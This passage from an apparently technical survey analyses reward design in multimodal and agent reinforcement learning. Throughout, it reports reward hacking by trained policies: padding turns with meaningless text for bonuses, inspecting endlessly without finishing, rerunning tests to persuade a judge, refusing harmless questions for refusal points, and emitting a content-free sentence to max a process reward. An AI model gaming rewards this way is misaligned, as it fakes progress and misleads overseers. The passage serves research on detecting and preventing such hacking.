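Bonuses for particular actions caused similar failures. In one run, looking up a frame number at least once earned 0.2 regardless of the answer. The policy requested the frame at 0:22 three times in one attempt, while its reasoning kept repeating that it needed to understand the question. Only the first request earned anything, so here too the behaviour went beyond what the reward favoured. In another run, with a bonus for requesting frames, the policy made several requests in one turn and filled the rest of the turn with meaningless text about "options" and "choices".

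### Paying for content or for existence

FrameThinker's turn bonus rewards the existence of a turn, while the judge in VAGEN rewards its content. If a turn's description, reasoning and prediction were replaced with empty but valid text, the turn would keep at most 0.5 of the usual 1.5 in VAGEN, for its layout, but would still earn FrameThinker's full 0.2 bonus. GUI-Shepherd is closer to VAGEN because its verdict depends on whether the action helps, though a good tap could still earn the reward without good reasoning.

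The number of turns still matters when rewards depend on the content of each turn, because the scores of good turns add up. A judge's turn scores can also lead to excess tool calls, as they did in a video-editing experiment. But every extra turn then has to contain something that the judge accepts. The strength of this protection depends on the judge, as the general phrases in VAGEN show.

A reward for valid syntax can encourage longer or shorter attempts. VAGEN gives it in every turn, which favours longer attempts. FrameThinker tried adding a format reward, but the policy soon stopped requesting frames, because every request risked a syntax error and answering at once was the safest way to earn the reward. FrameThinker removed the reward and instead relied on invalid actions ending the attempt before the policy can earn anything for its answer.

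### The reward FrameThinker kept

The final version gives bonuses for certain actions, but only if the answer is correct, and each kind of action counts once. In the main training run, looking up a frame number adds 0.5 and requesting frames adds 0.02, so a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.52.

The two bonuses differ because of what a program can check. A successful attempt may include frames from an irrelevant interval that did not help, but the frame number for a given time is a fact the policy can use in its next request.

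A fixed set of rules, called Cognitive Consistency Verification, then checks the whole attempt. The reward drops to zero if

- the policy repeats an action with exactly the same details,
- it looks up a frame number but doesn't use it in its next choice of frames,
- or the interval it requests differs from the one in its written reasoning.

He and colleagues added these rules because the conditional bonuses had stopped the collapse but still rewarded illogical actions in attempts that happened to succeed. The rules compare the reasoning with the action, not with the video. Reasoning that only repeats the action, as in the collapsed run, would presumably pass the third rule, but each additional turn would no longer increase the reward.

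The large bonus for looking up a time can still train the policy to do so unnecessarily. If every attempt at a question is correct, GRPO will favour those that looked up a frame number, even if the question mentions no time and the frames already shown contain the answer.

After training on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions that require finding clues in short films, FrameThinker scored 56.1% on it using an average of 10.2 frames. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.8% with 32 frames. Each request returns at least eight frames, so the trained policy made at most about 1.3 requests per question on average, which means it improved without long investigations.

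A second version, trained on a more varied set of 28,000 examples, beat the original model by an average of 10.4 points over six benchmarks. On LongVideo-Reason it reached 76.1% with about 21 frames, while LongVILA-R1 reached 72.0% with 512. These comparisons include the effects of the new actions, the worked examples and reinforcement learning, so the action bonuses can explain only part of the gain. Video-R1, another model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored slightly higher on two of the six benchmarks without requesting any frames.

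## Process rewards over long video-editing episodes

VAGEN's attempts last at most four turns and GUI-Shepherd's at most 15. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent that edits film trailers and can take up to 100 turns per task. Using the same model and tasks, they compared an outcome reward with a turn-level process reward that either stayed constant or faded to zero partway through training. With the constant process reward, the agent kept inspecting material and often ran out of budget before it finished. The fading process reward gave the best overall score, mostly because of its results on the longest task.

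### Four stages of editing a trailer

Zhao and colleagues started from 49 films and their released trailers. They divided each trailer into short stretches, generated a written description of each one, and built tasks around four stages of an editor's work:

- In Content Selection, the policy picks the shots that fit the description from 21 to 36 candidates. Its score is the F1 overlap with the shots in the real trailer.
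- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends, given the order and a target length.
- In Fine Cut, it works on a finished sequence of pictures. It chooses the dialogue, lines up the music, decides how each shot passes into the next, and renders the video.

The training set has 716 tasks from 43 films, and the validation set has 81 tasks from six other films. Every task starts from the correct result of the previous stage, so a bad selection can't spoil a later cut.

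Fixed rules score the first two types. The ordering score multiplies three measures: how close the shots are to their correct places, how many form a correctly ordered series, and how many neighbouring pairs match. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a video-production benchmark, also uses this score. It is strict, since swapping the first two of seven shots lowers it from 1 to 0.52. For Rough Cut, a fixed rule supplies 40% of the score and a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies most of the rest. Fine Cut depends entirely on that judge.

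One Fine Cut task from *Deadpool & Wolverine* has eight shots lasting 12.9 seconds in total, seven joins between them, and five pieces of dialogue, some of which don't belong in the scene. The policy takes only text and images as input, so it has to mix the sound using transcripts and measurements such as loudness. Before training, it averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut tasks and between 15 and 22 on the other task types.

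### A score for every turn

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplies the process rewards. It reads each rollout in windows of ten turns and gives every turn one of three scores:

- +1 for finding relevant new information, verifying a correction, or making an edit that clearly advances the task,
- 0 for routine file operations, repeated checks of unchanged material, and plain status updates,
- −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something, and persistent repetition.

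The judge can also abstain. Zhao and colleagues average three judgements per turn, so an 80-turn rollout needs 24 calls to the judge. An update with 128 such rollouts needs about 3,000 calls.

The judge receives the policy's actions and their results, but not its written reasoning, so the policy can't raise its process reward just by writing longer reasoning. It can still raise the reward by taking more actions that the judge approves.

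The advantage for turn t of rollout i is

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ + λ × (rᵢ,ₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

where Aᵢ is the rollout's usual GRPO advantage from the outcome reward and rᵢ,ₜ is the turn's process score. The mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ run over the scores of all the group's rollouts at the same turn number. The weight λ starts at 0.5.

Suppose that two of eight rollouts score +1 on their tenth turn and the other six score 0. The two good turns then each have a normalised score of about +1.6. If one of them belongs to a failed rollout with an outcome advantage of −0.5, that turn's tokens receive a total advantage of −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.3, so the update makes the turn more likely.

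*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, was trained with process weights applied only to positive advantages, which rules this out. The good turn would keep its advantage of −0.5. This is safer when the judge is unreliable, but the policy can't learn from the good turns in a failed attempt, and a long attempt may contain many of them.

Zhao and colleagues' formula compares turns with the same number across rollouts, even if the rollouts are at different stages of the edit. On turn 30, one rollout may be mixing sound while another is still looking through the shots. The formula also applies each process score only to its own turn, so a turn that makes a later success possible gets no process credit for it. VAGEN, in contrast, passes rewards back to earlier turns.

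### Scores after 50 updates

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy, the 9-billion-parameter multimodal model Qwen3.5-9B, for 50 updates, each with eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks. One run used only the outcome reward, another kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and a third reduced λ from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. They tested each final model four times on every validation task. Scores range from 0 to 1.

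| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Fading process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The figure of 0.46 follows from the other scores in its row.)

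With the fixed weight, the policy improved less than half as much overall as the outcome-only policy. Its Content Selection score fell below the untrained model's, to about 0.478, the score a policy would get by selecting every candidate. Fine Cut was the only type on which it beat the outcome-only policy.

The fading weight gave the best overall score, and Fine Cut accounts for nearly 90% of its lead over the outcome reward. On the other three types, the two were almost level, averaging 0.568 with the fading weight and 0.559 with the outcome reward.

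The Fine Cut result comes from 26 validation tasks. If the difference between two policies had a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.04. The fading weight's lead of 0.09 would then be a little over two standard errors, and the fixed weight's lead of 0.04 would be about one standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the tasks come from only six films.

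Zhao and colleagues also trained each version only once, with the same random seed. Testing a model four times reduces the noise from sampling its answers but doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. The lead on Fine Cut is large enough to take seriously, but the small differences on the other tasks could easily reverse.

### Inspecting without finishing

The process rewards also changed how the policies worked:

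| Per rollout, unless stated | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images inspected | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Share of rollouts cut off | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Share of turns with a self-correction phrase | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

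Under the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. Gao and colleagues measured this same pattern, and here the process reward is the proxy. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 in the outcome-only run.

Late in training, the policy kept gathering evidence but often failed to commit to a result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that looking at more images and checking more results helped at first, but then used up the budget of turns and tokens. A rollout without a valid answer file earns an outcome reward of zero. If every rollout that ran out of budget had scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 0.60, so unfinished work could explain the whole loss. However, the rollouts that finished may have been on easier tasks.

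The judge's rules could cause this. Inspecting another shot can count as new information and earn +1, while writing the answer file may count as a routine operation and earn 0. Suppose that on turn 30, five of eight rollouts are still inspecting shots and get +1, while the other three get 0, including one that writes its answer. The answer-writing turn then has a normalised score of about −1.2. Even if its rollout has an outcome advantage of +0.5, the total is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1, so the update makes the policy less likely to finish. Zhao and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

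The penalty for repetition would do little to stop such behaviour. It applies only when the agent runs the same shell command with matching output on three consecutive turns and there is evidence that the work was redundant, so an agent can avoid it by looking at a slightly different part of a shot. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar exploit in which an agent reruns the same test several times to convince a judge that it has been trying to fix a problem. The paper's remedy is to use programmatic checks that score each step −1 or 0, so a policy can't earn positive reward by satisfying them.

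FrameThinker's turn bonus led to empty turns before training collapsed, but the extra turns here often involved real inspection. The judge could score every turn correctly and still reward a policy that never finishes.

### How the weight faded

In the third run, the weight at update u, between updates 20 and 30, was

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

The cube makes it fall quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. It is zero from update 30 onwards, whereas the fading reasoning score in SophiaVL-R1 never reaches zero.

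This run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the comparison between them is fairly direct. It suggests that continuing with the full process reward caused the damage. Even with fading, the final policy made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only policy, but it ran out of budget in only 6.2% of rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues chose the fading window after seeing the fixed-weight run's training curves. A developer with a new task would not know in advance when to start fading, and might have to let one run fail first. The study doesn't report results for other windows, a smaller constant weight, or a sudden switch to outcome rewards at update 20, so the benefit may come from using less process reward overall rather than from this particular schedule.

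Another possible fix is to make process rewards depend on the result. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model to use tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little with outcome rewards alone. A video edit has no single correct answer, so this approach would need a threshold for an acceptable edit. Training could still collapse, as FrameThinker's did under a similar condition.

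The policy trained with the fading weight also wrote the longest reasoning and used the most self-correction phrases. The judge never read this reasoning, so the process reward can't have favoured its length directly. The self-correction count includes phrases such as "wait" or "my mistake" whether or not a correction follows, and longer reasoning has more chances to contain these phrases. These figures therefore don't show that the policy reasoned more deeply.

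### Why Fine Cut gained most

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that long rollouts mix good and bad turns, and an outcome reward gives every turn the same advantage. This problem is small if nearly all the turns in a rollout are good, and much larger if good and bad turns are about equally common.

They measure the mixture in a rollout with n₊ good turns and n₋ bad turns as

2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

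The result ignores neutral turns. It is 0 if the rest are all good or all bad, and 1 if good and bad turns are equally common. A rollout with 20 good turns and 2 bad ones scores 0.18, and one with 10 good and 20 bad scores 0.67.

For the untrained policy, the average was 0.651 on Fine Cut and between 0.297 and 0.390 on the other types. Only 17% of the Fine Cut turns were good and 36% were bad, while no other type had more than 13% bad turns. This fits the explanation, but Gemini 3.8 Flash both labelled the turns and supplied the process rewards. If it misjudges Fine Cut turns, the mixing score will be wrong too. The measurement also covers only one attempt at each task by the untrained policy.

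The number of turns on each type suggests another explanation:

| Average turns | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.3 | 15.3 | 21.8 | 87.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 34.8 | 32.3 | 37.7 | 65.4 |
| Fixed process weight | 70.4 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| Fading process weight | 31.6 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 75.7 |

With the fixed weight, the policy took 70 to 85 turns on every type. That is at least twice as many as the outcome-only policy took on the three shorter types, but about as many as the untrained policy took on Fine Cut. Fine Cut may have avoided the damage because it needs that many turns.

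Fine Cut differs from the other task types in more than length. It is the only one that involves mixing sound, the only one scored entirely by a model, and the one with the lowest starting score. To show that length itself matters, an experiment would need to vary length within one task type and keep everything else the same.

### Model judges and human viewers

The model that rewards each turn doesn't also grade the finished video, which prevents one obvious form of circularity. But both judges are Gemini models and may share biases. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the outcome reward during training and the final Fine Cut scores, so the policy may have learned some of its biases. This could affect the outcome-only run as well. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings of the finished videos.

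Cao and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in *AgenticVBench*, which uses written criteria to grade the more subjective parts of editing. They call for further study of how well graders agree and whether shallow edits can satisfy the criteria. In their tests, the best agent scored 30% at turning long videos into short ones, while human experts scored 95%.

In *Crayotter*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did ask people to compare edited videos. They also started from Qwen3.5-9B, but their method ranks several finished videos made for the same request and divides the resulting credit among segments of the editing process. A segment is a series of consecutive actions at the same stage. A small learned model determines which segments get most of the credit, and a cap limits how much each can receive.

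On *AgenticVBench*, this method scored 15.7%, compared with 12.0% when all the ranking credit went to the end of the rollout. But three people who compared videos without knowing which method had produced them showed little preference, choosing the segment method 51.6% of the time. They judged different tasks, so this doesn't contradict the benchmark result. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues degraded the recorded features of one segment at a time. The learned model gave that segment the most credit or blame in 20.8% of cases, compared with 11.9% for an equal division.

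### A target for every token

Zhao and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation, which gives the policy a target for every token instead of a reward. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced this method and reported good results in mathematics. The policy writes its own rollout. A frozen copy of the starting model then calculates the probability of each possible next token, using information the policy doesn't receive, such as the answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's.

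In video editing, the method failed with both kinds of private information. When the frozen copy had the reference answers, the policy scored 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's 0.284. When the frozen copy had Gemini's suggestions for the next action, the policy's score fell to 0.044, and its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. A model that already has the next action needs little reasoning to choose it, and the policy may have learned to skip the reasoning even though it didn't have the suggestion.

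With reference answers, averaging over all tokens in training may have diluted the useful signal too much. The 5% of turns where the policy and the copy disagreed most accounted for 47% of the total disagreement but only 18% of the tokens. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises standard distillation for weighting every token equally in long tasks, and *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the number of supervised tokens can greatly overstate how much there is to learn from them. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether dilution caused the failure. Their distillation runs also used one rollout per task instead of eight, so the policy trained on far fewer attempts over the same 50 updates.

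## A controlled study of reward hacking in multimodal training

In the video editing experiment, the fixed process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, but that experiment used only one policy and one algorithm. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues vary the reward, the algorithm and the size of the policy, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and compare each training reward with the verdicts of a stronger judge. Each of their rewards gives one score to a whole response, so the study doesn't test a PRM, but it shows how policies respond to exploitable rewards in general.

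Most of the experiments use questions about images, and the policy should answer the benign ones and refuse the risky ones. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models on 2,439 example responses, then trained them with GRPO on 649 questions, with eight rollouts per question. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is a much larger model from the same family. It uses the image, the question, the risk label and a reference response to determine whether the policy's response counts as hacking, for instance because it refuses a harmless question or gives a generic answer that ignores the image.

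### Counting the failures that training rewarded

The *hacking rate* is the share of the trained policy's responses that the judge labels as hacking. It doesn't measure what training changed, because the starting model may already have refused harmless questions. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, but only among questions where the trained policy's response gets a higher training reward than the starting model's.

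Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 questions, and the judge finds hacking in 33 of those 60 responses and in 7 of the other 40. The hacking rate is 40% (40 of 100), and the newly rewarded failure rate is 55% (33 of 60). The second rate is higher because hacking is more common where the reward rose. If the failures were inherited and unrelated to the reward, the two rates would be about equal.

Yao and colleagues found such a gap with two rewards, for both their smallest and largest policies, and concluded that training actively created failures. The measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because it doesn't check whether the starting model failed on the same question. For example, their rewards deduct 0.01 per word. If the starting model refused a harmless question in 60 words and the trained policy refuses it in 10, the reward rises and the measure counts an old failure as newly rewarded.

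### Points for refusing

The weakest reward for these questions scores only the structure of the response, mainly whether it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The paper calls this reward "outcome-only", but it never checks whether an answer is correct. Its main points are:

| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

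The policy doesn't receive the risk label. If it estimates that an unambiguous question has probability p of being risky, refusing earns an average reward of 4.5p − 1.5 and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore earns more when p is above one third. On an ambiguous question, refusing always earns 1.5 more than answering.

The structure reward also favours empty answers. Besides deducting for each word, it adds 0.1 for a response of more than five words. A helpful 100-word answer to a benign question scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.6, while any six-word response that doesn't refuse scores 1.54.

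A second, answer-aware reward shrinks the points for refusing or answering and adds 3√c, where c is the share of a reference response's words that appear in the policy's response. Covering a quarter of the reference adds 1.5. This is a looser relative of the key-step matching in R1-VL. These are the hacking rates on test questions with a clear risk label, in per cent:

| Size of policy | Structure reward | Answer-aware reward | Answer-aware reward with keyword check of the image |
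|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Word matching probably explains most of the improvement from the first column to the second. Without word matching, the answer-aware reward would still favour refusal at almost the same risk, 36% instead of 33%. But the judge also compares responses with a reference, so it may favour policies that have learned to copy the wording of references.

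### Larger policies and ambiguous questions

Under the structure reward, hacking fell by more than half from the smallest policy to the largest. Part of this drop may also come from the base models, since a larger model probably makes fewer such mistakes before training.

However, when the judge scored both models' responses from 0 to 10, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's responses scored lower than its starting model's. Its average fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 for the smallest policy. Under the answer-aware reward, the average rose at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the largest policy's responses still scored lower than the starting model's.

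Hacking became more common when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets. For the smallest policy, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the structure reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware reward. They attribute this to the design of the rewards, not the difficulty of the questions. The structure reward does favour refusing ambiguous questions, but the answer-aware reward penalises refusal. Since hacking rose by about five points under both, difficulty probably plays some part.

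### Checking the image with keywords or a model

The keyword check is meant to reward responses that use the image. Before training, a model listed the objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 on average. Naming a quarter of them adds 0.375 to the reward, and naming all of them adds 0.75. The check also deducts up to 1.6 for content words found in neither the list nor the reference response.

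A response that refuses unnecessarily can still earn the bonus if it mentions that the image contains knives, while a correct description in unexpected words loses points. With the check, the rate of reward hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at all four policy sizes. For the smallest policy, the increase is about seven of 320 responses, which could easily be due to chance. When ambiguous questions are included, that policy's rate was 36.7% with the check and 30.6% without it, a difference of about two standard errors.

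On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that looked at the image and graded how well it supported the response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. But this comparison changes the task as well as the check. The same model also graded the chart responses during training and served as the final judge, so the policy may simply have learned what that model accepts.

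*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, on text-only medical and science questions. It trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which agreed with a separate reference panel 76–82% of the time, and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. Performance peaked at 0.293 at step 200 with the weaker verifier, but was still improving when training ended at 0.316 with the stronger one. Even with the stronger verifier, the panel judged that 15–28% of the newly credited criteria had been credited wrongly, though that share didn't grow during training.

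### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

To compare algorithms, Yao and colleagues used a reward that ignores both the question and the image. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns 5 points, other responses with "sorry" or "cannot" earn 1, and everything else gets −1. Responses over 15 words also lose points.

The researchers trained policies with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts in the group, without dividing by the spread of the rewards. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell as policy size increased, from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

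Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards. If one of eight rollouts produces the exact sentence and the other seven get −1, the successful rollout's advantage is +6 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO.

With a lead of only 0.1, the advantage would be +0.1 under RLOO but still +2.65 under GRPO. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so GRPO could amplify a PRM's mistakes more than RLOO would. GRPO's good result here is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is safest with step scores.

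GRPO may also have hacked less because it learned more slowly. With the smallest policy, it took the longest to reach a high reward, and every run ended after two passes over 500 questions. Even so, 62–75% of its responses were worse than the starting model's. GRPO can hack much more severely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training with a flawed verifier raised the share of answers it accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

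### When wider search finds better exploits

The study's most relevant idea for exploratory training is that a policy that searches more widely may find better exploits instead of better solutions. Training can't reinforce an exploit until it appears in a rollout. If a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the exploit appears in 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts and 6.2% of groups of 64. Larger groups, a common remedy for long tasks on which most attempts fail, therefore increase the risk of reinforcing exploits.

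Wider search finds rare correct solutions in the same way. Whether it helps depends on how often each kind of response occurs and how the reward scores it.

Yao and colleagues didn't vary exploration separately, so their claim is an interpretation of the differences between algorithms. The work they cite for it, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), doesn't test it either. That paper compares GRPO with two algorithms that explore more, on a travel-planning task. More exploration raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 30.1% to about 37%, but a 7-billion-parameter policy did better with GRPO, at 62.8% against about 58%. The paper doesn't attribute that difference to reward hacking.

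More direct evidence comes from robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier chooses among N possible actions. Raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with a perfect verifier, but only to 47.0% with flawed ones. Although raising N still helped on average, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75 in one group of tasks, picked because reward hacking was strong there.

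PRMs show a similar weakness in text mathematics. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a PRM beat plain repeated sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew. Neither experiment trained the policy on the scores, so the policy couldn't learn to repeat the exploits.

Too little exploration can also trap a policy. The agents in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had discovered the safe strategy.

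### From whole responses to step scores

The hacking rates themselves don't apply to PRMs. Responses in the main experiments are a single turn of at most 256 tokens, so the policy can't collect reward by adding turns, as the video-editing agent did. The structure and extreme rewards were also designed to be easy to exploit.

The kinds of exploit carry over better. On chart questions, a format-only reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1. R1-VL and VAGEN also reward format, but only alongside other rewards.

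Reward hacking in mathematics can produce a response similar to the stock refusal. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 competition problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With one PRM, which scored each solution by its weakest step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and the policy ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematics, so there is no wrong step to lower its score. PURE also relies on the lowest step score, which does not protect against this exploit.

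With another PRM, which estimated the chance of success from the last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so the wording accounted for 43% of the gain. However, these problems are far too hard for such a small model, so training had little correct reasoning to reinforce.

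Researchers could also adapt the newly rewarded failure rate to step scores. They could take the steps whose PRM scores rose most compared with the starting policy's and have people count the errors. For Perceval, they could check the responses to questions where it found an error before training but not afterwards.

Additional PRMs may not be a substitute for such checks. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's success rate peaked and then fell while its process reward kept rising. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose during training, so the scores did not reveal the drop in success.

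### A model as the final judge

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their hacking rates may reflect the judge's biases, because they used a model instead of large-scale human labels. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of good responses would give a policy that never hacked a hacking rate of 5%, which is a large part of the 11.9% they found in the best case. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, found that the best vision-language judges they tested were right only 72% of the time when comparing two responses. The judge Yao and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-235B, is newer, but its accuracy on these safety questions is unknown.

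*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem with tasks whose outcomes and intermediate steps a program can check exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned from deliberately flawed verifiers while the exact verifier measured the true reward of every rollout. In every repeat of the experiment, the policy trained with one overly generous verifier earned less true reward than a policy trained on the exact reward. Another generous verifier did even more damage. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRMs mostly err by accepting incorrect steps, so PRMs tend to have the same fault.

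## Step credit without a separately trained reward model

The arguments against training a PRM are that it takes a lot of resources, that a policy can exploit it, and that step credit may be available without one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the first two arguments in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, where it listed PRMs among the approaches that had not worked. It gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels did not scale. A learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished answers.

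The results from URSA and video editing support DeepSeek's doubts, but GUI-Shepherd's results are evidence against them. The remaining point is the third, whether the same credit can be obtained with fewer resources.

### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with an outcome reward already contains a process reward whenever some rollouts begin with the same tokens. Suppose a policy attempts the umbrella and hat question four times, and the first two attempts open with exactly the same sentence:

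| Rollout | Umbrella bar | Hat bar | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |

The shared sentence receives an advantage of +1.73 from the first rollout and −0.58 from the second, or +1.15 in total. A PRM could produce the same update by scoring the sentence 0.5, the average reward of the two rollouts that contain it. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.43 gives the sentence an advantage of +0.58 in each rollout, which again adds up to +1.15.

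GRPO therefore reinforces the correct reading of the umbrella bar, even though it also appears in a failed attempt, and penalises the misreading of the hat bar. The hidden process reward is a Monte Carlo estimate like VisualPRM's, but it uses two continuations instead of 16.

The proof assumes that every token in the group counts equally in the loss, whereas the original GRPO first averages the loss within each rollout. It also assumes one update per batch of rollouts. Under these assumptions, the equivalence only regroups the terms of a sum, so it adds no information. If every rollout in a group fails, their advantages are still all zero.

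### How often rollouts share a beginning

Sullivan and Koller checked whether rollouts for the same question shared beginnings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on mathematics. With six rollouts per question, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared beginnings, and with 36 rollouts, none of 1,100 did. But a group counts as having one even if two rollouts share only their first word, so the proportion of a rollout's tokens that lies in a shared beginning is a better measure. That proportion increased sharply during training as the policy's answers became more alike.

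Nobody seems to have measured how much opening text long multimodal rollouts share, but the overlap is probably small. If two rollouts choose the same next token 98% of the time, they have a 36% chance of still matching after 50 tokens and a 0.004% chance after 500. The average overlap would be about 49 tokens, or half a percent of a 10,000-token rollout. Two video-editing attempts could inspect the same shots in the same order and still have almost no opening text in common, because the match has to be word for word. GeoSolver avoids this problem by branching its rollouts from common openings.

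### Counting a shared beginning once

Sullivan and Koller also found that, as a side effect, GRPO updates a shared opening once for every rollout that contains it. If three rollouts in a group of six share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each, the rollouts with that opening average 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42. GRPO then makes the opening less likely, even though the best rollout began with it, and gives this update three times the weight of a step that appears in only one rollout.

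λ-GRPO modifies GRPO by dividing each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. In a toy task used to test it, a small model chooses left or right four times, and the best path shares its first move with paths that earn a penalty. In one setting, the model trained with GRPO found the best path but had stopped taking it by the end of all five runs. With λ-GRPO, the model took that path 75% of the time.

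On five mathematics benchmarks, with two text models and two strengths of the KL penalty, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | KL penalty | Untrained | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

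The largest gain over plain GRPO, 7.4 points, comes from a setting where plain GRPO made the model worse, so nearly half of the gain comes from avoiding that decline. λ-GRPO also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as plain GRPO. It adds almost no compute, but it should help little where rollouts hardly overlap.

### Scoring a step by the probability of the answer

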